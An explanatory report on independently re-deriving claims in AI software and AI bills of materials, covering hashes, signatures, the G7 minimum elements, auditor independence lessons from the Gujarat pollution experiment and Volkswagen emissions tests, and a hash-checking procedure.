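# Independent Testing of AI Supply-Chain Documentation

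## What do AI supply-chain documents claim, and what does re-deriving a claim mean?

An AI system combines parts from many places. A company that sells a customer-service chatbot may have downloaded its model from a public repository, trained it further on the company's own records, installed open-source libraries to run it and connected it to outside services. These sources, and the steps that join them, form the system's supply chain. Suppliers document the chain in inventories, which are machine-readable lists of the system's parts and connections. Buyers and regulators use these lists to check, for instance, whether a newly discovered flaw in a library affects a product they depend on.

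An inventory is useful only if it is accurate. In an independent test, a party other than the supplier (the tester) works out the listed facts from the system itself and compares the results with the inventory. The usual alternative is to read the document and judge whether it is plausible.

### Inventories and the claims in them

The software bill of materials, or SBOM, is the established kind of inventory. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2024) describes it as a formal list of software components and dependencies (the other components that a program needs to run), with details about each and the relations between them. Normally, the supplier generates the SBOM and the customer uses it. Some jurisdictions, including the European Union, now require one.

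An AIBOM, or AI bill of materials, extends the SBOM to models, datasets and AI infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) notes that it is sometimes called an "SBOM for AI", and the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have adopted that term. The extension matters because a list of libraries does not identify a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from those weights.

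Suppose that Northquay, an invented company, publishes this entry for its support chatbot:

| Part | Name and version | Further details |
|---|---|---|
| Model | quay-chat-8b, version 2.1 | Hash of the weights file: 7be1…c04d |
| Dataset | support-tickets-2025 | Hash: 41b7…e90c; private |
| Library | fastserve 0.9.2 | Loads and runs the model |
| External API (an address at which one program calls another) | translate.example.com | Receives customer messages that are not in English |

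Each cell holds a claim, a statement that someone could in principle check, and Northquay is the claimant. The entry also implies that the chatbot has no other parts, and customers rely on that claim too. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency issued on 29 July with seventeen partner bodies, sets the goal that if a component is not listed, customers can conclude that a newly reported flaw in it does not affect them. If even one library is missing from the list, customers cannot safely draw that conclusion, even when every listed library is correct.

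### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 64-character hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. *zkSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) requires a hash function for which nobody can feasibly recover an input from its hash, find a second input with the same hash as a given one, or construct any two inputs with the same hash. So if the published hash of a weights file matches the hash a tester computes from a copy, the tester can take the two files to be identical, byte for byte. The match does not show whether the model is safe or whether it was trained on the data the supplier names.

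A digital signature ties a document to the holder of a key. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. A signing program computes the signature from the document and the private key, and anyone can then check the signature using the document and the public key. The check fails if somebody has altered the document since it was signed. However, the key holder can sign a false statement, and a tester relying on the check needs good grounds for believing that the public key belongs to the supplier. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, reports that researchers have urged suppliers to sign SBOMs but that the practice has not spread widely, so a tester may find no signature to check.

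An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, which is a file or set of files that someone ships or runs. It may state who built the artifact, from what inputs and by what steps. In-toto is a widely cited framework that produces a signed record of each step. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform built around in-toto. The platform fetches the dataset and the starting model, runs the training in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, writes the hashes into a signed in-toto record, and then generates and signs an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). The platform makes these records instead of the model's creator. Vandendriessche and colleagues regard model cards, the descriptive pages that creators write about their own models, as self-declaration rather than verifiable evidence. Their approach requires everyone to trust the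 platform instead, and their proof of concept accepts only pre-approved training workflows.

### The G7 minimum elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of what an SBOM for AI should contain at the least. It has fifty elements in seven clusters:

- Metadata: the inventory itself, such as its author, date, format and signature.
- System level properties: the AI system as a whole, including its components and the movement of data between them.
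- Models: name, version, producer, hash, architecture, training methods and licence of each model.
- Datasets properties: identity, content, origin, hash and sensitivity of the data used over the model's life.
- Infrastructure: the software and hardware needed to run the system.
- Security properties: protective controls, certifications and links to vulnerability information.
- Key performance indicators: security benchmarks and operational figures such as uptime.

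The elements are voluntary, and the working group says that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself and that users have to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, liked many of the clusters but said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* that many are "hard to measure or even hard to define". Five elements are definite enough for a tester to work on.

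The model hash value is the most straightforward claim. The working group's examples are a hash of the weights, the model file or other model-related artifacts. Since the supplier can choose what to hash, a tester who hashes a different set of files will get a different value even if the supplier is honest. The inventory must also name the hash algorithm as a separate element.

Anyone who holds a dataset can check its hash in the same way, but outsiders often do not have the dataset. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends that in regulated and sensitive settings, the inventory refer to the data by hash and identifier without exposing it. An outside tester then has nothing to compare the hash with. The hash still commits the supplier, because an auditor who later gains access can check whether the supplier has produced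 the same dataset.

Documentation of system components and infrastructure software consists of lists covering models, databases, libraries, frameworks, firmware and runtime environments. A tester can build the same kind of list from a running system. In July 2026, Google released a tool that does this for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. According to @IT's *Google、Kubernetesで動く“野良AI”を棚卸しするOSS「k8s-aibom」公開* (2026), the tool labels each item as declared, inferred or unresolved. A "declared" model is one that the operator named in a configuration file, so the name is still a claim that nobody has checked against the model's weights.

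The system data flow element covers the endpoints where data enters and leaves, the APIs of external services, and two-way traffic such as a model's web searches. A tester can record the system's outgoing network traffic (egress) and compare the observed destinations with the declared ones.

### Review, signature check and re-derivation

The 2026 minimum elements for SBOMs briefly address validation. The author signature, which was not in the 2021 edition, assures customers that the SBOM is the one its author created. Customers who also want to confirm that the data are accurate, complete and cover every component need other measures, which CISA says fall outside the minimum elements. It suggests starting with open-source repositories and tools that analyse compiled programs, which can reveal components that the SBOM omits.

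Three different activities go by the name of checking an inventory, and they answer different questions.

Review means examining the document for form, completeness and plausibility. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, carried out one part of a review at great scale. They generated AIBOMs for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public hub for sharing models, and scored each out of 100 with an existing tool. The tool awards points in five categories by the rule

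$$\text{points} = \frac{\text{fields present}}{\text{fields in the category}} \times \text{weight}$$

and deducts a percentage when important fields are missing. Every AIBOM had all the required fields. Documentation from model cards, the category with the largest weight, averaged only 19.5%, and the mean score was 54.3. Fewer than four in ten AIBOMs named a dataset, so for most of these models a tester would have no dataset claim to test. The AIBOMs came from an automated generator that read the models' public pages, so the figures measure how much those pages offer and not how carefully suppliers write inventories. More to the point, the rule counts fields. A false entry earns the same points as a true one.

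Checking the signature shows only whether the inventory is the one Northquay signed. The tester runs the check using the inventory, its signature and the company's public key. The check would fail if an intruder had changed "fastserve 0.9.2" to "fastserve 0.9.3" after Northquay signed, but it would not detect a wrong version that Northquay had typed before signing.

Re-deriving a claim means producing the claimed fact again from the system or its inputs, with the tester's own tools. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case, demonstrated at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory with the openly available model GPT-OSS-20B. Large models come as several weight files, called shards. An automated check computed each shard's SHA-256 hash, compared it with the expected value, and blocked a shard in which the team had altered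 a single byte. Because the fault was deliberate, the demonstration shows that the mechanism works but not how often real shards differ from their documentation.

Northquay's inventory can pass a review and a signature check and still fail re-derivation. A reviewer finds every field filled in, the format valid and the contents sensible for a support chatbot, and the signature verifies. The tester then installs the chatbot from the package that ordinary customers receive. The weights file's hash is b2f0…91aa, but the inventory lists 7be1…c04d. The installation includes fastserve 0.9.2, as listed, but also crashnote, a library the inventory omits. Over a day of use, the chatbot contacts translate.example.com and an undeclared host, metrics.example.net. The tester cannot check the dataset's hash because the dataset is private.

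The tester has found three discrepancies between the documents' claims and the re-derived results, but does not yet know what caused them. Northquay may have updated the model and forgotten to issue a new inventory, or it may have generated the inventory from source code, before a build process added crashnote. CISA asks authors to record the phase in which they generated a list, which it calls the "generation context", because lists from different phases can legitimately differ. It also asks them to mark missing data as either unknown or withheld. A tester should respect that distinction, because an author who openly withholds a dataset hash has made no claim about its value.

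### What "adversarial" adds

Discrepancies can also be deliberate. An adversarial tester looks for evidence against a claim and designs the test to detect concealment as well as error. With Northquay's library list, a cooperative tester might only confirm that fastserve is installed. An adversarial tester also checks what else is installed, using a copy obtained through a channel where Northquay could not prepare a special version for the test.

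A supplier may falsify an SBOM for ordinary commercial reasons. Sorger and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that must decide whether to disconnect its clinical system just after researchers disclose a severe flaw in a common library. The vendor has a commercial interest in playing down its exposure. Their list of threats includes a supplier who edits an SBOM after such a disclosure to hide the vulnerable component, and one who gives regulators the full SBOM but gives business customers a fake version that looks safe.

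Cryptography can reveal some kinds of tampering with a software bill of materials (SBOM). In one scheme, the supplier publishes a signed commitment to the SBOM's contents in a public log, which makes it possible to detect whether the supplier later changes the SBOM or shows different customers different versions. Customers can then ask whether the SBOM lists a vulnerable component and receive a mathematical proof of the answer. But the proof covers only the SBOM the supplier submitted. A supplier who left the component out beforehand could still provide a valid proof that the SBOM doesn't list it, and only examining the software would expose the omission.

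Confidentiality also makes concealment harder to detect. *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (2025) examines SBOMs in which encryption hides some fields from some readers. If a dishonest party deletes a field that a customer has no right to decrypt, the customer cannot tell whether the field was deleted or access to it was restricted further. An adversarial tester therefore treats a hidden field as unverified and checks the system for the component it may describe.

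### Which G7 fields can an outsider re-derive?

How much a tester can re-derive depends on the field. When Nathanson and colleagues filled in their own AIBOM, many entries rested on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and they concluded that "verifiability must drive scope". The G7 agencies do not divide their fifty elements by whether a tester can re-derive them. For a tester who can run a delivered copy of the system but has no access to the supplier's staff, records or training environment, a reasonable division makes seven elements re-derivable, twenty-four partly so and nineteen not. A tester could re-derive less for a system that runs only on the supplier's servers.

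| From outside | G7 elements | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Re-derivable | Model hash value; model hash algorithm | The tester hashes the delivered files with the named algorithm and compares. |
| Re-derivable | Model properties | The weights and configuration files reveal the parameter count and architecture. |
| Re-derivable | Model input-output properties; system input/output properties | The tester sends inputs of each declared type and examines the outputs. |
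| Re-derivable | SBOM data format name and version | The tester parses the file against the published format. |
| Partly | System components; infrastructure software | Tools can list what is installed and loaded, but they miss some embedded code and see nothing on the supplier's servers. |
| Partly | System data flow | Recorded traffic shows destinations during the test. Encryption may hide the content, and a rare connection may not occur. |
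| Partly | Dataset hash, content, statistical properties and sensitivity | The tester can compute or inspect these for a public dataset, and not without the data. |
| Partly | Model identifier and version; dataset identifier | A public registry may hold a copy for comparison. A private label leads nowhere. |
| Partly | SBOM dependency relationship | Package records show which component includes which. Code that a developer adapted from elsewhere may leave no trace. |
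| Partly | SBOM tool name and version; SBOM generation context | Running the same tool on the same inputs may reproduce the list, but the supplier may hold those inputs. |
| Partly | Model description | Tests can probe capabilities and limitations. Checking ancestry requires a copy of the earlier model. |
| Partly | Model and dataset licences; model external references; cybersecurity policy information; vulnerability referencing | The tester can follow each link and read the text, but cannot establish, for example, that a licensor held the rights. |
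| Partly | Infrastructure hardware | The tester can inspect machines on site, not those of a cloud provider. |
| Partly | Security controls | The tester can probe filters and access controls, not staff procedures. |
| Partly | Security metrics; operational performance KPIs | The tester can rerun public benchmarks and measure response times. Past uptime and incident records stay with the supplier. |
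| Not re-derivable | SBOM author signature | Only the holder of the private key can produce it; the tester verifies it instead. |
| Not re-derivable | SBOM author, version and timestamp | They concern the making of the document, which the system does not record. |
| Not re-derivable | System and model names, producers and timestamps; system version; intended application area; dataset name and description | The producer assigns these labels and purposes. |
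| Not re-derivable | System data usage | Logging and reuse of customer data take place on the supplier's side. |
| Not re-derivable | Model training properties; dataset provenance; dataset dependency relationship | These are past events, and the delivered files hold no full record of them. |
| Not re-derivable | Security compliance | The certifying body can confirm that a certificate exists, which adds a second party's statement and no new measurement. |

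## Why should someone other than the claimant do the checking?

Northquay could test its own inventory. Its engineers hold the weights, the private dataset and the build machines, so they can check facts that an outsider cannot. But there are two reasons not to rely on their result alone. First, Northquay wants its inventory to pass. Second, a faulty tool or compromised machine that produced a false claim will usually confirm it if it is also used for the check, even when everyone at the company is honest.

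Conflict of interest and shared error need different remedies. An outside tester has no stake in the result, but one who runs Northquay's own scanner on Northquay's build machine will repeat the errors that setup makes. A team inside Northquay can avoid many of those errors by downloading the chatbot as a customer would and examining it with unrelated tools, though it still has a stake in the result.

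### Shared error

Suppose Northquay generated its library inventory from the manifest, the file in which developers name the libraries their program needs. The manifest includes fastserve but not crashnote, because the build process adds crashnote later. An engineer who checks the inventory by running the same generator on the same manifest will get a perfect match every time, even though the inventory omits crashnote.

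Repeating a check helps only if the errors are at least partly independent. If two scanners each miss one component in ten, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same component about once in a hundred. Running the first scanner twice would still miss one in ten. Most real pairs of tools probably fall between these two cases, since many tools read the same package records.

A compromised build machine is worse, because it can insert malicious code before anyone computes a hash. The supplier then hashes the altered package and publishes the result, so recomputing the hash from that package gives the same value and doesn't reveal the change.

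In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source library that programs use to call language models. Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* reports that investigators suspect the breach began with an earlier attack on Trivy, a scanner that developers run to find security problems. *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon*, an advisory from the security vendor Integrity360, reports that on 24 March the attackers used a stolen access token to publish a malicious version, 1.82.7, on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and followed it with 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The token was real, so a check that the upload came from the project's own account would have passed.

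Researchers at another organisation, FutureSearch, discovered the compromise 56 minutes after the second release. They had run the package, and a mistake in the malware made it copy itself until their machine crashed. This is only modest support for having outsiders run the delivered software, because better-written malware would not have crashed the machine.

### Interest: the Gujarat experiment

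A stake in the result can bias a check even when nobody intends to lie. Psychological research by Max Bazerman and colleagues suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's affairs cannot stay impartial even if they mean to. Testers need to know how large this effect is in practice and whether changing the arrangements can reduce it.

The best evidence comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had had to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. On paper, the system had safeguards: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same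 plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out. Duflo and colleagues inferred from this gap that auditors were often not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants. In about half of them, the treatment group, it changed four things:

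1. The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool and not from the plant. In the first year it was a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
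4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings agreed with the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants in the control group, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. The results for airborne particles are the easiest to picture. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported 93% of plants as within it, and the repeat measurements put 59% over it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention:

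| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Control group (plant chooses and pays) | 73% | 19% |
| Treatment group | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The treatment cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows. Average pollution from plants in the treatment group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

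Some audit firms worked in both the treatment and control groups at the same time, fifteen of them in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same firm and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a treatment plant than at a control plant. The improvement therefore came from the same firms reporting differently when someone other than the plant chose them, paid them and checked their work, not from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

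The experiment cannot show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because the treatment plants received all four together. Two comparisons give some indication. Reported pollution at treatment plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors working at control plants became more accurate after a repeat visit to one of their clients. But neither comparison was part of the random assignment, and the authors call the evidence on repeat visits tentative.

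### What carries over to software

The repeat measurements are the part of the treatment that resembles re-derivation, because someone with no stake in the result went back to the plant and measured again. This was done mainly to check the auditor, so the closest counterpart in software would be a second tester who repeats a random fifth of the first tester's work.

Such repeat checks are easier for software, at least for hashes. Emissions change from day to day, so a single disagreement between auditor and college proved little, and the researchers had to rely on averages. Hashing the same file always gives the same result, so one mismatch establishes a discrepancy. A computer can also check every file instead of a fifth of them.

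Other features of the Gujarat audits apply less well to AI suppliers. A supplier can easily give a tester a special build, whereas a factory cannot substitute another chimney for the audit. Plants did, however, know the dates of the auditors' own visits and could have run their filters harder on those days. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, which gave plants a reason to care what the auditor wrote. A customer who finds an undeclared library in a chatbot usually has no such power. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

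The experiment is also evidence specifically about the effect of having a stake in the result. Auditors and college staff used the same technology and standard procedures, so a misleading procedure would have led both to record the same wrong figure.

### Shared procedure: the Volkswagen tests

That is roughly what happened with Volkswagen's diesel cars. To be approved for sale in the United States, a car model has to meet emission limits in a laboratory test, where it follows a fixed driving pattern on rollers. Volkswagen installed a "defeat device", software that recognised the test and ran the pollution controls properly only then.

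The discovery began with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, which hired West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The university tested them in the spring of 2013, using portable instruments that the cars carried while they were driving, on routes in California that covered motorways, cities and hills. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* gives the results for nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs:

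| Car, by its pollution control | On the road | On the certification cycle in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Lean NOx trap | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, below the limit |
| Urea-based system, first car | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, below the limit |
| Urea-based system, second car | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads | Not tested |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens. The third car met the limit on most routes, so the portable instruments were probably not reading high.

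The measurements in the laboratory column took place at the California Air Resources Board's own test facility, and the regulator had no interest in helping Volkswagen pass. It still got a passing result because it followed the procedure that the software was written to recognise. The Congressional Research Service reports that neither of the two existing programmes for checking cars already in use had indicated a problem. An independent tester who repeats the claimant's procedure exactly can be deceived in the same way, so a tester also needs to vary the conditions. For Northquay's chatbot, that could mean recording network traffic on an ordinary working day as well as during a scripted demonstration.

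According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the university's researchers, the ICCT wanted to show European legislators that low nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels were feasible. Nobody on the project set out to catch a cheat. The work also didn't need a large budget, as Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project award at about $69,387.

But a high ratio did not prove wrongdoing. Dan Carder, another member of the team, pointed out in a West Virginia University article (2017) that the United States had no on-road emission standard for light vehicles, and that differences of three to four times would not have surprised him. Most of the 2013 readings were far above that range, but the second Volkswagen's lowest readings, at five times the limit, were not far above it. The researchers had found a discrepancy but could not say what caused it.

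Finding the cause took longer. The university submitted its report in May 2014, but Volkswagen engineers didn't admit to the California regulator that they had used a defeat device until September 2015. The ICCT recounts that US authorities then issued a notice of violation covering half a million vehicles. Outsiders produced the measurement, but getting an explanation required regulators who could refuse to let the company sell its cars.

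### The case for self-checking

A supplier's own check has four real advantages, and an outside test does not replace it.

The first is Northquay's access to its own records and data. It can use its records to check some of the G7 elements, such as where a dataset came from, that an outsider can't check even with a delivered copy. It can also hash its private dataset in minutes.

Northquay's engineers also know which files they hashed and why two of their lists differ, so they are less likely than a newcomer to report a discrepancy that does not exist.

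A supplier can also work faster, checking every release before it goes out, whereas an outside test may take days and cover one version. The two malicious LiteLLM releases appeared within 15 minutes of each other, which is faster than any outside tester works.

Finally, self-checking is cheaper. In Gujarat, the fee for a properly measured audit was almost twice what plants had been paying. A software supplier that already has a build pipeline can add a hash comparison at almost no cost.

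Separating checkers from the business side within a company may also help. Duflo and colleagues cite research on a credit rating agency (a firm that grades how likely borrowers are to repay) in which an internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business. By analogy, a supplier could assign the check to people who are not responsible for meeting the release date.

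It makes sense for the supplier to check its own documentation first, because this will catch many ordinary mistakes, such as an inventory that nobody updated after the model changed. But a supplier's own check gives customers little reason to believe the result, since they see only the results the supplier decided to publish. They can't tell a supplier that failed its check and kept quiet from one that never ran it.

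### Outside testers whom the claimant pays

One could object that most outside testers are not independent either, because the person who pays for a test is very often the one who hopes to pass it. The auditors in Gujarat were outside firms with certificates, and more than a quarter of their readings were false passes.

Financial auditing has the same arrangement. Bloomberg Tax's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* describes the collapse of First Brands Group, a car parts supplier whose financing arrangements had masked more than $10 billion of debt. Its auditor, BDO USA, had issued a clean opinion six months earlier. BDO defends its audit, denies that it knew of the hidden financing and says that fraud is hard to detect when managers deliberately conceal it. If that defence is right, as it may well be, the problem was access more than payment, because even an honest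 auditor can be wrong when it works from records that management supplies.

Evidence from credit ratings suggests more directly that money influences the results. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is only a correlation, but it fits what happened in Gujarat.

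In March 2026 similar complaints arose in the technology industry about Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining security certifications. These include SOC 2, a report in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's security controls. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that an anonymous post on the newsletter platform Substack accused Delve of generating identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of controls and passing certifications to unaccredited firms overseas. Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates.

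Delve replied on 20 March that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports, according to TechInformed's summary. It said that the final reports come only from independent licensed auditors, whom a customer may either find for itself or pick from a group that Delve works with. On 24 March Delve offered its customers free repeat audits and independent penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system.

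LiteLLM was a Delve customer, and some coverage linked the allegations to the malware. The link is weak because a SOC 2 report covers a company's controls and procedures, and even a flawless one would not show whether version 1.82.8 of a package contained malicious code. The audit structure Delve describes is more relevant here, because the company seeking the certificate is the paying customer and may choose its auditor from a network maintained by Delve, its software provider. This doesn't show that any particular report is false, but a reader told that "an independent auditor confirmed it" would still have several questions to ask.

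### Degrees of independence

Independence is a matter of degree and has several parts. Four questions cover most of what a reader of a test report needs to know about the tester's independence.

| Question | Least independent | In between | Most independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the tester? | The claimant, who can withhold payment or future work | The claimant pays a fixed fee in advance, or pays into a common pool | A customer, regulator or research funder |
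| Who chooses the tester? | The claimant, after shopping around | The claimant, from a list that someone else maintains | A customer or regulator, or a random draw |
| Whose tools and procedure? | The claimant's tools, on the claimant's machines | The claimant's tools, on the tester's machines | The tester's own tools, unrelated to those that made the inventory, under conditions the claimant did not set |
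| Who supplies the artifact? | The claimant, who prepares a copy for the test | The claimant, but the tester compares it with a customer's copy | The tester, through the channel that ordinary customers use |

Who pays and chooses the tester affects whether the tester has a stake in the result. If the tester uses the claimant's tools and procedures, both may make the same errors. Where the tester gets the artifact matters for both reasons, because a copy supplied specially for the test may be meant to hide something, or may just be an older build that someone had on hand.

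A strong answer to one question does not make up for a weak answer to another. The California laboratory was strong on payment and choice but used the procedure that Volkswagen expected, so it missed the defeat device. The Gujarat treatment fixed payment and choice and left the tools unchanged, which was the right remedy because the problem was misreporting by auditors, not faulty instruments. West Virginia University did well on all four questions. The ICCT paid for the work and chose the university, which brought its own instruments and tested cars of the kind sold to the public.

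How much it matters who pays the tester also depends on whether others can repeat the test. Suppose Northquay hires a tester, who falsely reports that the weights file matches the published hash 7be1…c04d. Any customer with the package could repeat the calculation in a minute and get b2f0…91aa, so the tester would be risking its reputation by lying. Now suppose the tester reports that Northquay's private training data contain nothing sensitive. No customer can repeat that test, so readers have to rely on the tester's honesty, and who paid matters much more.

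A tester paid by the claimant can still produce useful evidence if the report lists the exact artifact, tools and steps, so that someone else can repeat the test. Limited independence is most damaging when the result depends on judgement or private access.

### What the rules require

European and American rules mostly accept the supplier's own declaration, and they ask for an outside check only in certain cases.

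The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, covering at least the product's top-level dependencies. An SBOM that lists only those dependencies could leave out crashnote if another library had brought it in. Manufacturers keep the SBOM with their technical documentation and do not have to publish it, but market surveillance authorities can request it.

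How a manufacturer shows that it meets the Act depends on the product:

- For ordinary products, the manufacturer assesses its own product and declares that it conforms.
- For "important" products in class I, such as password managers, self-assessment is enough only if the manufacturer fully applies recognised standards or certification. Otherwise an outside body must take part.
- For "important" products in class II, such as firewalls, an outside assessment or certification is compulsory.
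- For "critical" products, such as smartcards, the EU can demand certification under a European scheme. Until it does, the class II rules apply.

Makers of open-source products in the "important" classes may instead assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation, which lets anyone check it. Where the Act requires an outside body, the manufacturer applies to one of its choice from a list that public authorities maintain. This is the middle position in the table above.

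The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Annex IV of the EU's AI Act calls for documentation of a system's architecture, software components, training data and testing, but does not require an AIBOM. For most systems the Act classes as high-risk, the provider will assess conformity itself.

The United States has moved away from a uniform federal requirement. From 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to use only software whose producers had attested that they followed secure development practices. Producers normally attested for themselves. An executive order of January 2025 directed the government to collect supporting evidence from suppliers and directed CISA to validate a sample of the attestations. CISA's checks would have been a little like the repeat visits in Gujarat, but on documents. A new administration removed those provisions in June 2025, and in January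 2026 the budget office withdrew the attestation requirement as well, in memorandum M-26-05. Agencies now set their own requirements according to risk. They may still use the old attestation form, and they may require an SBOM by contract.

In 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, announced a programme called Software Fast Track and said that vendors would submit their own SBOMs together with one from a third party. The department could then compare the two for differences. The comparison would be most useful if the third party built its list from the delivered software with different tools, because a list generated from the vendor's manifest would repeat the vendor's omissions.

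Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI proposes that outside auditors verify leading AI developers' claims about safety and security, with secure access to the companies' unpublished information. Its scheme has four assurance levels, so that readers can tell how thorough an audit was. These audits would cover far more than inventories, and could check claims that nobody can verify from a delivered copy, such as how a supplier trained its model.

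The Institute for Security and Technology's June 2026 memo proposes using contracts rather than independent auditing, and mentions outside assessments and certifications only as options. Suppliers would first have to track the components in their AI systems and answer questions about them. A full AIBOM requirement would follow once there is agreement on what an AIBOM should contain. The memo accepts that the first stage depends on suppliers' attestations, and warns that self-attestation against vague requirements may give suppliers too little reason to collect the data. It suggests that contract law and the law on false claims can reduce this risk.

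Its most useful point for a tester is that once a contract includes an AIBOM, a delivered product that deviates from the list can be a breach of contract "on its face". The buyer would only have to show that the product contained an undeclared library, not that the library did any harm.

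## How does a tester check an artifact hash?

The hard part of checking a hash is choosing the right bytes, since the calculation is easy. A match means little if the tester hashed a copy that no customer uses, or if the supplier left an important file out of the calculation.

### The procedure

A tester checking the hash that Northquay lists for quay-chat-8b would proceed as follows:

1. Take the inventory from one channel, such as Northquay's documentation site, and note the hash, the algorithm and the files it covers.
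2. Take the artifact from another channel. One copy should come from the public repository and a second from the machine that answers users' requests.
3. Compute the hash of each copy with software that Northquay did not supply.
4. Compare all 64 characters of each result with the published value.

Getting a file and its hash through separate channels protects against an intruder who controls the download page and can replace both. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes how users of the company's NGC Catalog download a model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate in three steps. All three come from NVIDIA, so a tester worried about an intruder there would need to confirm the certificate some other way, for example by comparing it with a copy saved months earlier.

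In step 4, the tester compares every character of the two hashes. If the tester compared only the first eight, an attacker would need about 4.3 billion attempts on average to find a match, which is within reach of an ordinary computer.

The advice about software in step 3 is based on a past bug. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, maintains a widely used tool for signing and verifying models. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 fixed a bug in which the command-line program reported a pass even when signature verification had failed. A tester who relied on that program alone could have approved an altered model. Most operating systems include a basic hashing command, which a tester can use as a free second check on each file. A contributor to Sigstore has also written a version of the tool in another programming language, Go.

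Hashing rarely takes long enough to be an obstacle. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* describes it as the slowest part of signing or verification, because the time grows with the model's size. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in the NGC Catalog is 131 GB. A machine that reads and hashes 500 megabytes a second would hash it in under five minutes.

### Repository copy and server copy

Suppose Northquay posts the weights of quay-chat-8b in a public repository and also runs the chatbot on its own servers. The tester downloads the repository copy and computes its hash, 7be1…c04d, which matches the inventory. But the server is set to load whatever model is in a folder called "current" when it starts. Last month an engineer put a retrained model there, and its hash is b2f0…91aa. The repository copy passes the check even though the inventory is wrong about the chatbot that customers use.

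To catch this, the tester needs to know which files the server loads. The tester can check the start-up settings first, but logging every file the program opens as it starts is more reliable. A common problem is a symbolic link, which looks like a file but points to another one elsewhere. An operator can redirect the link after the test without touching the file the tester hashed. By default, Sigstore's tool stops with an error when it finds a symbolic link.

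The timing of the check also matters, because a server reads the weights into memory once and may then run for weeks while the file on disk changes. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google and NVIDIA, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) verifying a model right after download and, ideally, again just before the program loads it from disk. Google (2025) similarly advises checking at every step, including when someone uploads a model to a hub or selects it for deployment. A tester can apply this advice by asking the operator to restart the server and hashing the files immediately before and after the server loads them.

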